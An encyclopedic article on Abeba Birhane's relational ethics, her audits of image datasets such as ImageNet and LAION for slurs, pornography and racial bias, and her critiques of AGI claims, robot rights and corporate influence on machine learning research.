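# Abeba Birhane's dataset audits and her critique of AGI and existential-risk claims

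## Birhane's career and her view of persons and machines

Abeba Birhane is an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist who studies the harms artificial intelligence (AI) causes and whose interests it serves. She founded the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin in 2024 and leads it. Much of her reputation comes from audits, which are systematic inspections of a dataset, model or product for harms, usually by people who did not build it. She also argues that talk of human-like machines and human extinction misdescribes the technology and helps the companies that sell it.

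Birhane studied psychology and philosophy and took a master's degree in cognitive science before starting a doctorate at University College Dublin. About halfway through the doctorate, her interests shifted towards AI systems with "real consequences on actual people", as she told the MacArthur Foundation, which helps fund her lab. Her thesis, *Automating Ambiguity*, accordingly ranges from the philosophy of mind to the contents of image datasets. It is dated October 2021, but the AI Accountability Lab's *People* page gives 2022 as the year of her PhD, probably because that was when the university conferred the degree. She also worked at Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, before moving to Trinity, and has sat on AI advisory bodies for the United Nations and the Irish government.

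Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, which is part of the dispute about how near it is. Existential risk from AI is the risk that it causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's prospects. Researchers who worry about AI fall roughly into two fields, AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics researchers mostly study the harms of existing systems, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of badly paid workers, and ask who profits from them. AI safety researchers mostly study how to keep increasingly capable systems doing what people intend, and many of them count extinction among the possible failures. The fields overlap, since a hiring tool that discriminates may also fail to do what its buyer wanted. Birhane works in AI ethics, and her objections to AGI start from an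 account of what a person is.

### A person through other persons

Birhane (2017) gave that account in *Descartes was wrong*, published in the online magazine Aeon, which contrasts the French philosopher René Descartes with ubuntu, a philosophy from sub-Saharan Africa. Descartes looked for something he could not doubt and found it in his own thinking: "I think, therefore I am." On this view, a solitary mind is first sure of itself and only later works out what it can know of other people. Ubuntu puts relations with other people first. As Birhane explained the tradition, a newborn baby is not yet a person because it has no *ena*, or selfhood, and acquires one through its dealings with others over time. She found a similar idea in the Russian philosopher Mikhail Bakhtin, who held that truth arises in dialogue between people, not inside one person's head. Her title draws on a Zulu saying, "a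 person is a person through other persons", which she judged a better account than Descartes's.

The contrast oversimplifies the history a little. *Descartes was wrong* criticises Descartes as he is usually portrayed, but *Why We Are Not “Persons”* (2018) points to many passages in which he stresses that we are human beings, and associates the idea of a person who could migrate between bodies with John Locke instead. The meaning of the saying raises a more serious difficulty. *Knowledge of Persons* defines individualism as the view that individuals come before their relations both in how they come to exist and in how we should analyse them. Facts about infancy bear on how selves come to exist but do not settle how we should analyse them, because someone may owe her language and character to her parents and still have a toothache that does not consist in a relation to anybody. Philosophy Talk's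 *Because You Are, I Am* raises a similar doubt, suggesting that people describe themselves through their relations partly because whoever is asking wants to know how to relate to them.

Birhane's later work requires only the claim that nobody can understand or judge people well without considering their circumstances. This claim is much easier to defend than the full thesis.

### What relational ethics asks of an algorithm

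Birhane brought the idea into computing with her Dublin colleague Fred Cummins. *Algorithmic Injustices* (Birhane and Cummins, 2019) sketched an approach they called relational ethics, which Birhane developed at length in *Algorithmic injustice* (2021). It starts from people's relations and from those most harmed, rather than from abstract principles or isolated individuals. Besides ubuntu and Bakhtin, it draws on enactive cognition, the view that thinking is something a living body does in dealing with the world and with others, not the processing of stored symbols. It also draws on Black feminist thought, especially the work of the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who distinguishes knowledge gained through detached reasoning from wisdom gained through lived experience. Birhane infers that people harmed by a system are better placed than its designers to recognise the harm, so an ethical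 inquiry should begin with them.

A hiring tool shows what this adds. Amazon trained one on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and had dropped it by 2018 after finding that it discriminated against women. The standard remedy for such a problem is a fairness metric, a number that compares how a system treats different groups. One common metric, demographic parity, requires that

P(shortlisted | woman) = P(shortlisted | man),

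which means that the tool shortlists the same share of women as of men. Engineers can often adjust a system until an equation like this holds. Birhane would then still ask what the tool is for, who benefits from it and who gets hurt. She describes automated hiring systems as tools for rejecting applicants who do not fit certain boxes, with past success at the company defining the boxes. Can a rejected applicant find out why, and contest it? Why did so few women apply in the first place, and how did the company treat those it hired? The answers might lead the company to change the workplace, or to do without the tool altogether. No value of the metric could tell it to do either.

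*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a case in which the two approaches differ more sharply. A bank's algorithm lends less often to members of an ethnic minority, but the gap disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history. Discrimination at school, in housing and at work has left members of the group poorer, and so less likely to repay. Someone who cares only about accurate scoring can call the algorithm unbiased. Birhane wants the analyst to ask why the pattern exists before using it to predict anything, and to notice that each refused loan helps perpetuate it. *Precision justice* quotes a related demand from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin for tools that examine how institutions produce risk instead of scoring the individuals who carry it.

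Two people who distrust each other can calculate the same metric and get the same answer, an advantage that Birhane's questions lack. A regulator can also enforce a threshold more easily than a habit of mind. Birhane says she offers critical examination, not "solutions", and she leaves open how a data worker should consult a community about harms that neither of them can yet see. A company with thousands of applicants must also choose among them somehow, and human recruiters learn from the past too. Her questions seem most useful before anyone builds the tool, when it is still easy to decide against it.

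Her writing on the algorithmic self extends this view. Companies collect data on people's purchases, movements and browsing, infer what sort of people they are, and act on the inference, often without telling them. If other people help make us who we are, scoring and recommendation systems increasingly do too, and the companies set nearly all the terms of that relationship.

### Predicting people

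In *The Impossibility of Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane (2021) went further and argued that machines cannot precisely predict human behaviour at all. She describes people and societies as complex adaptive systems, whose parts keep adjusting to one another, so that the whole has a history and never settles. She cites the enactivist writers Ezequiel Di Paolo, Elena Cuffari and Hanne De Jaegher, who hold that living bodies have "more in common with hurricanes than with statues". To automate a process reliably, engineers must understand it completely and specify it from beginning to end, which nobody can do for a person who is still changing.

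Birhane holds that people are unpredictable in principle, and that more data or computing power would not change this. She relies on the complexity theorist Paul Cilliers, who maintained that complexity cannot be compressed, so a model that left nothing out would be no simpler than the thing it modelled. Every usable model leaves things out, and its builder has to choose the omissions without ever being certain that they do not matter.

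Machine learning tries to predict this moving target from records of its past. It finds correlations but not their causes, and when institutions act on the results, they change what happens next. Predictive policing is her clearest example. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have always patrolled one more heavily, so 60 of every 100 recorded offences come from there. A model trained on these records will assign 60 per cent of patrols to that district. Because officers record the crime they are present to see, next year's records will again split roughly 60 to 40, and the model will look accurate. If the police send every spare patrol to the top-ranked district, the gap in recorded crime will grow. Benjamin proposes calling such systems "crime production algorithms", and Birhane agrees. She adds that because the records contain past injustices, repeating them mostly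 harms the people who already suffered them.

Useful prediction needs only statistical regularity. A car insurer can make money without knowing which of its customers will crash this year. Birhane grants much of this. She accepts that because people have habits and societies have norms, one may be able to predict a person's "general dynamics" in a particular setting for a while, and she does not oppose all prediction or classification. She repeats an illustration in which the best model of a human being can be a portrait, a shop mannequin or a pig, depending on whether one wants to remember a friend, buy clothes or study biology. Her objection is that the stable patterns a model picks up include prejudices, and that a forecaster who treats them as the truth about people helps to build a future that resembles the past.

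This answer is reasonable, but it claims much less than the word "impossibility" suggests. Few developers need certainty about individuals, and Cilliers's argument rules out perfect models but not adequate ones. The remaining claim is an empirical one about what happens when institutions act on predictions, which depends on the action they take. For example, a school that gives tutors to the pupils it predicts will drop out is trying to prevent the outcome it predicted.

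Birhane's argument is stronger when she questions the accuracy of such tools. She cites the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who had researchers use a rich dataset to predict how the lives of children from vulnerable families would turn out. The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark. That is good reason for a welfare office to distrust a vendor's promises, but a poor result with one dataset cannot show that accurate prediction is impossible in principle.

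### Language as something people do

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, raise the same issue because they appear to have captured language, one of the most social things people do. *Large Models of What?*, which Birhane wrote with the psychologist Marek McGann, rejects two assumptions that they find behind claims that LLMs have mastered language. The first, language completeness, is the idea that a language is a distinct and finished thing whose essential features a model could capture. The second, data completeness, is the idea that data can contain all of a language. From an enactive point of view, language is a way of acting. A transcript of a quarrel preserves the words, but not the tone, the shared history or the possibility that someone would walk out.

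Birhane and McGann name three features of language that LLMs lack and probably cannot have under current designs. Embodiment means that speakers are living bodies, with needs and a place in the world. Participation means that speakers make meaning together, in exchanges that no single speaker controls. Precariousness means that a living thing has to keep working to stay alive, and that its relationships can also fail, so something is always at stake when it speaks.

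All this fits a bare model well enough. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) describes such a model as doing one thing, predicting which words are likely to follow a given fragment of text. The paper separates the bare model from the larger system around it, and the larger system is a harder case. For example, an AI agent working on a software project for several days runs code, reads the error messages, keeps notes, and asks its user what she meant. The agent and the user change each other's plans through this exchange, which looks like at least some participation. An agent in a robot also has a body of a sort, with sensors, motors and a battery that can run flat.

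Precariousness holds up best under the test. A cell that stops feeding itself falls apart, but a robot returns to its charger because an engineer set a threshold, and if it fails to return, its parts stay undamaged until somebody plugs it in.

Functionalists hold that a mental state depends on how it connects inputs, other states and behaviour, not on what it is made of. If an agent can follow an instruction, notice that it has misunderstood, and repair the misunderstanding, they would ask what precariousness adds to its use of language. Enactivists can reply that nothing matters to the agent, so its words commit it to nothing. The two sides really disagree about whether caring about the outcome is part of understanding or merely accompanies it in animals like us, and a description of how humans talk will not settle that.

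Other critics have attacked the sharp line between living things and machines. In *Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Downes responded to a summary of the argument, calling it "wrong in some interesting ways" and doubting that embodiment, participation and precariousness lie beyond computation. The biologist Michael Levin thinks the right description depends on the task. He observes in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* that a good orthopaedic surgeon treats the body as a mechanical machine and a good psychotherapist does not. Ladyman and Nefdt argue in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* that LLMs are good scientific models of certain aspects of human language. That is compatible with Birhane's own remark about the portrait and the mannequin, and it suggests that completeness was too strict a requirement. Developers can give up both assumptions and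 still have a system that drafts contracts. Birhane and McGann's argument is about what LLMs are, and it doesn't limit the tasks they can do.

### The case against robot rights

In *Robot Rights?* (2020), Birhane and Jelle van Dijk, a design researcher, argue that a robot, unlike a person or an animal, is not the kind of thing to which anyone could grant or refuse rights. The usual materialist argument for robot rights holds that a human mind is a complicated physical process, that engineers could in principle build another, and that they would then have no good reason to refuse it the rights that people have. Birhane and van Dijk accept that this reasoning is valid but reject its starting point. They reply that human beings are living bodies embedded in social practices, and that machines are things people use within those practices, as a blind person uses a cane.

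For the same reason, they disagree with the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who had written that robots should be slaves. A robot was never human, so nobody can dehumanise it. They compare a person who mistreats a robot to the participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, who thought they were giving a stranger painful electric shocks. Several participants were distressed for a long time afterwards, though the actor playing the victim had suffered no injustice. Treating robots as slaves might likewise be bad for us and for society without wronging the robot.

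Their practical complaint is that the debate focuses on protecting robots rather than the people they harm. In October 2019 a wheelchair user, Emily Ackerman, described being stuck in the road because a delivery robot from Starship Technologies was blocking the ramp to the pavement. They write that asking whether a ban would infringe the robot's rights is "like protecting the gun instead of the victim". They also doubt that anyone could say where the rights holder begins and ends, since supposedly autonomous systems depend on engineers and on badly paid workers who label their data.

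Birhane and van Dijk later wrote *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024) with the law professor Frank Pasquale. They compare robot rights to the rights of corporations, which in their view have mainly strengthened capital against workers, consumers and voters. They argue that talk of sentient machines becomes a "smoke screen" that could help the owners of harmful systems escape liability. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) repeats the warning for the chatbot era. The appeal from a 2025 Vatican meeting on AI, which Birhane attended, also rejects legal personhood for AI.

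Both sides of the debate over AI rights can draw on corporate law. Legal personhood can be granted in part, as *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) points out with the example of New Zealand's Whanganui River, so a legislature could give a machine one narrow right and withhold the rest. States can also dissolve the corporations they create. For that reason, *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) treats corporate-style rights for AI as posing no special problem of control. Its concern is the case in which courts hold that an AI system is a natural person, with rights that no state may revoke. Birhane and her co-authors worry instead that a state may find a company very hard to sue even when it could dissolve it.

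David Gunkel, the philosopher whose book *Robot Rights* prompted much of the debate, argues in The MIT Press Reader's *2020: The Year of Robot Rights* that supporters and opponents both assume everything must be either a person or a piece of property. He considers this division arbitrary and culturally specific. He does not claim that machines are sentient, and he points out that rights need not be human rights. His example, which *The Virginia Incident* (2022) examines, is a 2017 Virginia law that gave delivery robots the rights and responsibilities of pedestrians. The law illustrates his point, but it also supports Birhane's case, because the delivery company benefits when its robots may use the pavement.

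Gunkel's position on relations is harder for Birhane to answer, because he and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh also want to move away from the isolated individual. Coeckelbergh concludes that if moral standing depends on how people relate to a thing, seeing a robot as an intelligent other can be as valid as seeing it as a mere machine. Birhane and van Dijk answer that people relate to one another through machines, which remain parts of human practice however fond of them people become. They add that listing robots with slaves and women, as groups once denied rights, insults the people on the list. The ubuntu saying that persons make persons cannot settle the matter, because it leaves open who counts as a person.

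The Sentience Institute has traced how the question of AI rights grew into a research field, with roots in animal ethics and environmental ethics, among others. Researchers who take AI welfare seriously argue that there is no agreed theory of consciousness, and that on some of the leading theories a system with the right organisation would be conscious whatever it was made of. A modest chance that some AI system can suffer would then justify modest precautions, such as studying the question and avoiding needless cruelty. Owners could still be held responsible for what their systems do, just as the law can punish a man for beating his dog and also make him pay when it bites someone.

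Birhane and van Dijk responded to the appeal to uncertainty by writing that their disbelief in true AI, even if mistaken, would do less harm than repeated optimism about fictional machines. They were counting harm to people. If some machines could suffer, wrongly dismissing them would harm the machines too, and the total harm would grow with the number of such machines that companies ran.

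## What the audits of image datasets found

In her audits, Birhane applies relational ethics to training data by examining who appears in it and how they are treated. Image-recognition software learns from millions of labelled photographs, which researchers have mostly collected from the web without asking the people in them. For her first large audit, Birhane and the machine-learning researcher Vinay Prabhu examined both the labels and the pictures.

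### Slurs in the labels

Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, examined two influential collections, 80 Million Tiny Images and ImageNet. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built Tiny Images by gathering web pictures for some 76,000 nouns from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. As a record of English, WordNet has good reason to include slurs, but in Tiny Images racist and misogynistic terms became labels for photographs of people. Prabhu and Birhane charted how many images appeared under a selection of these terms and recommended deleting the offensive labels.

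MIT went further and withdrew its whole dataset in 2020, after the press reported on a draft of the audit. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) quotes MIT's explanation that checking the set by hand would not work, because it had 80 million images, each only 32 by 32 pixels, and people often could not make out what they showed.

ImageNet also takes its categories from WordNet, and its own team had already concluded that only 158 of its 2,832 categories for people should stay. Prabhu and Birhane focused on the images in a well-known subset of about 1.2 million. They ran existing models to detect faces, estimate age and gender, and score nudity, then used the scores to decide where to search by hand. The models detected faces in 83,436 images. Searching by hand, Prabhu and Birhane confirmed 62 images as misogynistic, including pornography and photographs taken up women's skirts. All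 62 were in five categories of swimwear, underwear and miniskirts.

Sixty-two is a minimum, because nobody checked the rest by hand. The face counts are also rough. The number of people was 101,070 or 132,201, depending on the model, and the authors called classifying gender from appearance scientifically flawed. Their main worry, however common such pictures were, was that a blackmailer could identify the women in them. Using a commercial face search engine, the authors could easily name women in the photographs, including teachers and medical professionals.

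### Captions from the open web

By 2021 developers wanted images paired with descriptions instead of single labels. Web pages store such descriptions in their code as alt text, which screen-reading software reads aloud to blind people. LAION, a German non-profit, took images and their alt text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and released about 414 million pairs as LAION-400M.

To choose the pairs, LAION used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a piece of text fits an image. CLIP turns the image into one list of numbers, u, and the text into another, v, and compares their directions:

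similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

LAION dropped pairs that scored below 0.3 out of a possible 1. This removes pairs whose captions do not match their pictures, but it does not remove pornographic pictures with explicit captions, because those match very well.

In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) used a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins to show that CLIP is itself biased. CLIP gave a score of 0.28 to a caption describing an astronaut with the American flag and 0.31 to one describing a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit. LAION's filter would have dropped the true caption and kept the false one. The auditors wrote both captions themselves, so the example shows that the filter can fail this way but not how often it does.

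LAION also offered a search page for the dataset. When the auditors searched for words such as "aunty", "Nigerian" and "big" in September 2021, they got pornography, and some of the images they found showed rape. They also searched for terms such as "CEO" and "terrorist" to look for stereotypes, and judged that the results favoured European and American points of view. The search page ran on CLIP, which could have been at fault instead of the data, so they also counted words in the captions and web addresses. Of 34,516 entries with "desi" (a word for South Asian people and things) in the caption, 34 per cent also contained a term from a short list that included "porn", "sex" and "hot". The share was 28 per cent for "Latina" and 16 per cent for "nun". Much of the pattern probably arises because pornographic sites sort their pictures by ethnicity and family role, while people rarely caption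 ordinary photographs of their aunts for the public.

The word list was crude, however. A string match for "hot" also catches "photo" and "hotel", and an entry containing "nun" and "adult" may be for a costume in adult sizes. LAION's safety flag rated 9,327 of the 11,782 suspect "desi" entries as unlikely to be unsafe. Birhane and colleagues took this as evidence that the flag was unreliable, but it could also mean that the list had caught innocent pictures. The results they saw on the search page support their interpretation, but only a hand count of the matches could show how often each method was wrong.

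Schuhmann (2021) announced the dataset in *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset*, calling it "non-curated" and unsuitable for real-world products. LAION also said its filter had removed only images detected as illegal, and that users could extract a "safe" subset with the flag or a stricter CLIP threshold. The licence, however, put few restrictions on how others could use the dataset. The auditors thought the licence might be unsuitable for such material, and suggested considering one for non-commercial research only.

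### The Hate Content Rate

LAION's next release, LAION-5B, was more than ten times larger. Many developers believed that errors in such data would matter less and less as it grew, a view Birhane and her co-authors call "scale beats noise". Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested this belief in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* by comparing LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of the new release, which has about 2.3 billion pairs. Later that year, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues presented the caption study separately in *Into the LAION's Den*.

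They first drew 100,000 captions at random from each of the files that make up the datasets, which gave 3.2 million captions from the smaller set and 12.8 million from the larger. They then ran these through pysentimiento, a free text classifier that estimates the probability that a text is hateful, targeted at someone, or aggressive. A caption failed if any of the three probabilities exceeded a threshold, usually 0.5. The Hate Content Rate is the percentage that failed:

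HCR = 100 × (captions that failed) / (captions sampled).

The rate rose from 0.298 per cent in LAION-400M to 0.344 per cent in LAION-2B-en, an increase of about 15 per cent, or 46 more captions in every 100,000. The paper's headline figure of 12 per cent is deliberately cautious, because it compares the top of the margin of error for the smaller set with the bottom of the margin for the larger one. If the samples are representative, LAION-400M contains about 1.2 million such captions and LAION-2B-en about 8 million. Most of that increase comes from the larger set's size, since it would have contained nearly 7 million even at LAION-400M's rate.

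The classifier processes only text, so it misses a degrading picture with a bland caption. It also flags text that few people would call hate speech. Examples in the two papers include a headline about taxes and illegal immigrants, which scored 0.90 for hatefulness, and a plea to a man to burn his trousers, which scored 0.52 for aggression. Birhane and colleagues said they knew of no research on how well the tool works on different varieties of English, and asked others to repeat the test with different classifiers. The comparison between the datasets can still be valid if the classifier's mistakes are equally common in both, but it could mislead if the larger one has, say, more political headlines.

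The study shows that the two datasets differ, since the gap is far too large to be an accident of sampling, but it doesn't show that size caused the difference. A random 400 million pairs from LAION-2B-en would have about the same rate as the whole, so something other than the number of pairs must have changed. The authors suggest two possible causes. LAION may have drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl, and it had relaxed the CLIP threshold from 0.3 to 0.28. Their result is better read as a warning that, in practice, people enlarge datasets by accepting material they would once have rejected. It is also evidence against the hope that growth alone would dilute the hateful captions.

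In the same study, about 0.24 per cent of the images that LAION's safety classifier rated as safe had captions that scored above 0.5 for hatefulness. Some of these captions described sexual violence against women, although the pictures were inoffensive. A filter that checks only images will miss such pairs, and developers can fix that by filtering the text as well.

### Eight labels for a portrait

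In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) also examined how such data affects the models trained on it. They tested CLIP models from OpenCLIP, an open-source project, on portraits of 597 people. The sitters had consented, received payment and identified their own race and gender from a short list. All wore the same grey T-shirt and kept a neutral expression.

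For each portrait, the researchers had the model score eight captions of the form "a photo of a…". The endings were human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal and suspicious person. Apart from "human being", they took the list from OpenAI's own bias test. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the similarity scores s into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(label) = exp(100 × s(label)) / sum of exp(100 × s) over all eight labels.

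Multiplying the scores by 100 magnifies small differences between them. Suppose "criminal" scores 0.22, "human being" scores 0.20, and the other labels score far lower. The formula then gives "criminal" 88 per cent and "human being" 12 per cent, though the two captions fit the picture to nearly the same degree.

The table gives the percentage of men's portraits for which "criminal" ranked highest. The smaller model, ViT-B-32, has about 151 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the larger, ViT-L-14, has 428 million.

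| Men | Smaller model, 400M pairs | Smaller model, 2B pairs | Larger model, 400M pairs | Larger model, 2B pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 99 | 80 | 12 | 77 |
| Latino | 98 | 51 | 2 | 71 |
| White | 89 | 33 | 8 | 61 |
| Asian | 89 | 10 | 0 | 29 |

In the larger model, more data raised the rate by 65 percentage points for Black men and 69 for Latino men. The paper gives these increases as "65%" and "69%", which are too low if read as relative changes, since the rate for Black men became six times as high. In the smaller model, the same increase in data lowered the rate by 20 points for Black men and 47 for Latino men. In their 2023 paper, the team had tested only the larger design, so they missed this reversal. A 2024 press release from the Mozilla Foundation, where Birhane was an adviser, nevertheless announced as a general result that larger datasets make models more likely to label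 Black and Latino people criminals. The researchers had tested 14 models, but only three designs had a version trained on each dataset, and only one of those designs was large.

In the larger model, the figure for White men also rose, by 53 points, and the gap between Black and White men grew from 4 points to 16. In the smaller model, the totals improved but the gap grew from 10 points to 46, and Black men gained least from the improvement. In the third design, also small, the gap narrowed slightly.

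The forced choice matters a great deal. Seven of the eight labels are insulting, and the only decent one is an odd description of a portrait, because hardly anyone captions a photograph "a human being". The test offered no option such as "a man in a grey T-shirt" and no way to decline. Birhane and colleagues concede that changing the labels, the wording of the captions or the model could easily flip the results. Their breakdown also shows that, for Black men, more data mostly replaced one insulting label with another. In the larger model, "criminal" rose by 63 points on average while "suspicious person" fell by 65, and "human being" hardly changed.

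The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often a deployed product would label someone a criminal. The ranking of the groups is harder to dismiss, since everyone pictured wore the same clothes and was classified with the same labels, and the authors had copied the standard procedure from the models' published example code. Overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the larger model improved by 1.5 points on ImageNet, the usual test, when its training data grew.

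Independent work gives some support to the idea that a model trained on more data can learn more prejudice. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, studied the snap judgements people make about character from faces. The larger a CLIP model's dataset, the more closely the structure of its biases resembled the structure of human biases, as would be expected of a model that learns more from its data.

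### How bias passes from data to models

Birhane's team had compared models without knowing who appeared next to which words in the training data. In October 2025, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues supplied much of that information in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They used software to search nearly all of the dataset's images for people and to label the perceived gender and race of about 200 million of the people it found. Two human annotators checked a sample of 648. On race, the annotators disagreed with the software about as often as with each other, and both kinds of disagreement were common.

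The team then selected images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words. Men appeared in these images 57 per cent more often than in the dataset as a whole. People the software classified as Black appeared 51 per cent more often, and those it classified as Middle Eastern 206 per cent more often, while those it classified as White and as East Asian each appeared 22 per cent less often. The person pictured might be a victim or a police officer rather than a criminal, but CLIP still learns from the pairing of image and caption.

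To trace the effect on models, they took more than 2,000 words for social roles and traits, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they measured how often its pictures showed women rather than men, and how strongly a trained model associated it with either gender. A linear fit between the two measures accounted for roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in gender bias between words, both in CLIP models and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. This is good evidence that much of the models' gender bias comes directly from their data. The rest may come from indirect associations, or from training that amplifies bias in the data.

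The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not White. The study confirms that LAION-400M links Black people with crime and that gender bias passes from data to models fairly predictably. It does not trace the "criminal" labels in Birhane's experiment to their source. Tracing them would require retraining the same model on rebalanced data.

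### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

LAION took its datasets, including LAION-5B and LAION-400M, offline on 19 December 2023 because of another team's work. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory had searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material and found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. LAION (2023) replied that its datasets contained only links to public web pages and no images, that it had filtered for illegal content before release, and that it was acting out of caution.

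A cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, was released in August 2024. Child-protection organisations had supplied lists of hashes, digital fingerprints of known abuse images and links, which let LAION (2024) remove 2,236 matching links without opening them. One edition also leaves out most pornography, which removed 176 million pairs, or about 3 per cent. Users must now state their affiliation and agree to use the data for research, a step towards the restricted release that Birhane and her co-authors had proposed in 2021. LAION called 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but the figure covers only material the organisations already knew about.

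LAION, in turn, complained that the Stanford researchers had known of the links for weeks or months, while it learned of their report from a journalist a day before publication. It said earlier notice would have let it act sooner. It also argued that open datasets are safer because anyone can inspect and correct them. But it accepted that current filters alone could not guarantee protection from abuse material, which is close to what Birhane's team had been saying about filters in general. Cleaning the dataset does nothing to models already trained on it. Thiel praised the new version but wanted developers to withdraw the "tainted models" too, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The company Runway removed one old version of Stable Diffusion that week, describing the removal as planned.

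### Which audits have consequences

In *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024), Birhane and four co-authors sorted audits by who carries them out, from academics and journalists to regulators and law firms. They concluded that only some audits lead to the accountability the auditors want. Her own audits have also had mixed results. MIT withdrew Tiny Images after the press covered the story, but LAION-400M stayed online for two years after her team reported that it contained pornography and images of rape. It came down when Thiel documented material that is a crime to possess. In 2019, ImageNet's curators recommended removing most of their categories for people, but Birhane and colleagues found that Google was still training new models on the unfiltered set in 2021. Birhane argued in a 2022 Nature piece, *The unseen Black faces of AI algorithms*, that audits can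 have wider effects over time. The piece discussed the influence of Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study of commercial face-analysis tools.

Auditing a dataset also costs far more than collecting it. LAION told donors in 2021 that every $5,000 would add at least a billion image-text pairs. Downloading LAION-2B-en takes 6.2 terabytes of storage, and Birhane and colleagues could not afford to analyse its images thoroughly.

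The training data for most leading models is not available to download. OpenAI never released the 400 million image-text pairs used to train the original CLIP, and Google kept the data for its Imagen and Parti image generators private. LAION noted in 2024 that even companies that publish their models' weights, such as Meta and Mistral, do not disclose how they assembled their training data. Public criticism therefore falls mainly on the organisations that let outsiders inspect their data.

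Auditors can still test a finished product from outside. Birhane, Prabhu and John Whaley tested the automatic image-cropping tools of Twitter, Google and Apple, and found that Twitter's tool often cropped photographs of women to their bodies when there were logos in the background. Such tests can expose a fault but seldom show whether the data caused it. The comparison in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* was possible because OpenCLIP had published models of the same designs trained on two datasets of different sizes. Birhane and colleagues knew of no other source that had done this.

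## Whom AI research and regulation serve

Researchers kept using datasets like those Birhane audited because their field rewarded the results. She argues that AI research and government regulation of it serve the interests of those who pay. She and her colleagues have looked for evidence in research papers, patents and news reports.

### What influential papers praise

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, analysed the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and marked every sentence that presented some quality as desirable. For example, they labelled a claim to beat earlier methods "performance" and a claim to run faster "efficiency". They started from a short list of ethical principles, added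 other values as they found them, and finished with 59.

Performance appeared in 96 per cent of the 100 papers, generalisation to new data or tasks in 89, building on past work in 88, quantitative evidence in 85, efficiency in 84 and novelty in 77. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, though the annotators were looking for such ethical principles. Sixty-eight per cent mentioned no social need, 17 per cent named one without explaining how the work would meet it, 11 per cent gave some explanation, and 4 per cent argued the point rigorously. Ninety-eight papers never mentioned that the work might do harm.

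Two people annotated 40 per cent of the papers independently. They agreed on 87 per cent of their decisions about values, but that figure flatters them, because most values are missing from most sentences and two careless annotators would often agree by marking nothing. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Annotators agreed moderately on which values each paper contained (kappa = 0.45). Birhane's thesis had reported 0.61, using a different version of the statistic. Agreement was higher on social need (0.60) and possible harm (0.79), so the findings that matter most to her argument are also more reliable.

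The team chose highly cited papers because they show what the field rewarded, but such papers are not typical. The most cited work often introduces a general tool, such as a faster way to train a model, whose many uses are hard to foresee. Failing to discuss harm is easier to excuse in those papers than in the ones on face-swapping and on identifying people in images, which did not discuss it either. In 2020, just after the sample ends, NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, so the 98 per cent figure describes the field before that rule. Only a new sample could show whether the rule changed researchers' priorities or just led them to add a paragraph to their papers.

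Others have since adapted the method, aiming to detect research values with software. For *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), three researchers read 100 abstracts and settled on ten values, two of which cover ethics and effects on society. Birhane's team had earlier tried automatic labelling and found it favoured values that are easy to spot and missed subtler ones.

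The team also argued that the field's favourite values concentrate power. Only 15 per cent of the papers that praised efficiency valued needing few resources. Many of the rest presented efficiency as a way to train bigger models on more data, which helps whoever already owns the most computers. This is plausible, but a more efficient method also helps a poorly funded university, and it is impossible to tell from a paper's wording which effect is larger.

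The share of papers with a corporate author or corporate funding rose from 45 per cent in 2008/09 to 79 per cent in 2018/19, and the share tied to the largest technology firms rose from 21 to 66 per cent. If these ties had shaped the field's values, one would expect the values to differ between papers with and without them, or between earlier and later papers. Birhane and colleagues left comparisons between years to future research and said only that corporate influence is "consistent with" the values they found. University researchers also have their own reasons to value accuracy, speed and novelty, since these win them publications and jobs.

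### From computer vision to surveillance patents

Patents show more directly what people want from research. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), by Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues including Birhane, examined computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. It linked more than 19,000 papers published at the field's main conference between 1990 and 2020 to more than 23,000 patents that cited them. Nature published a version in 2025.

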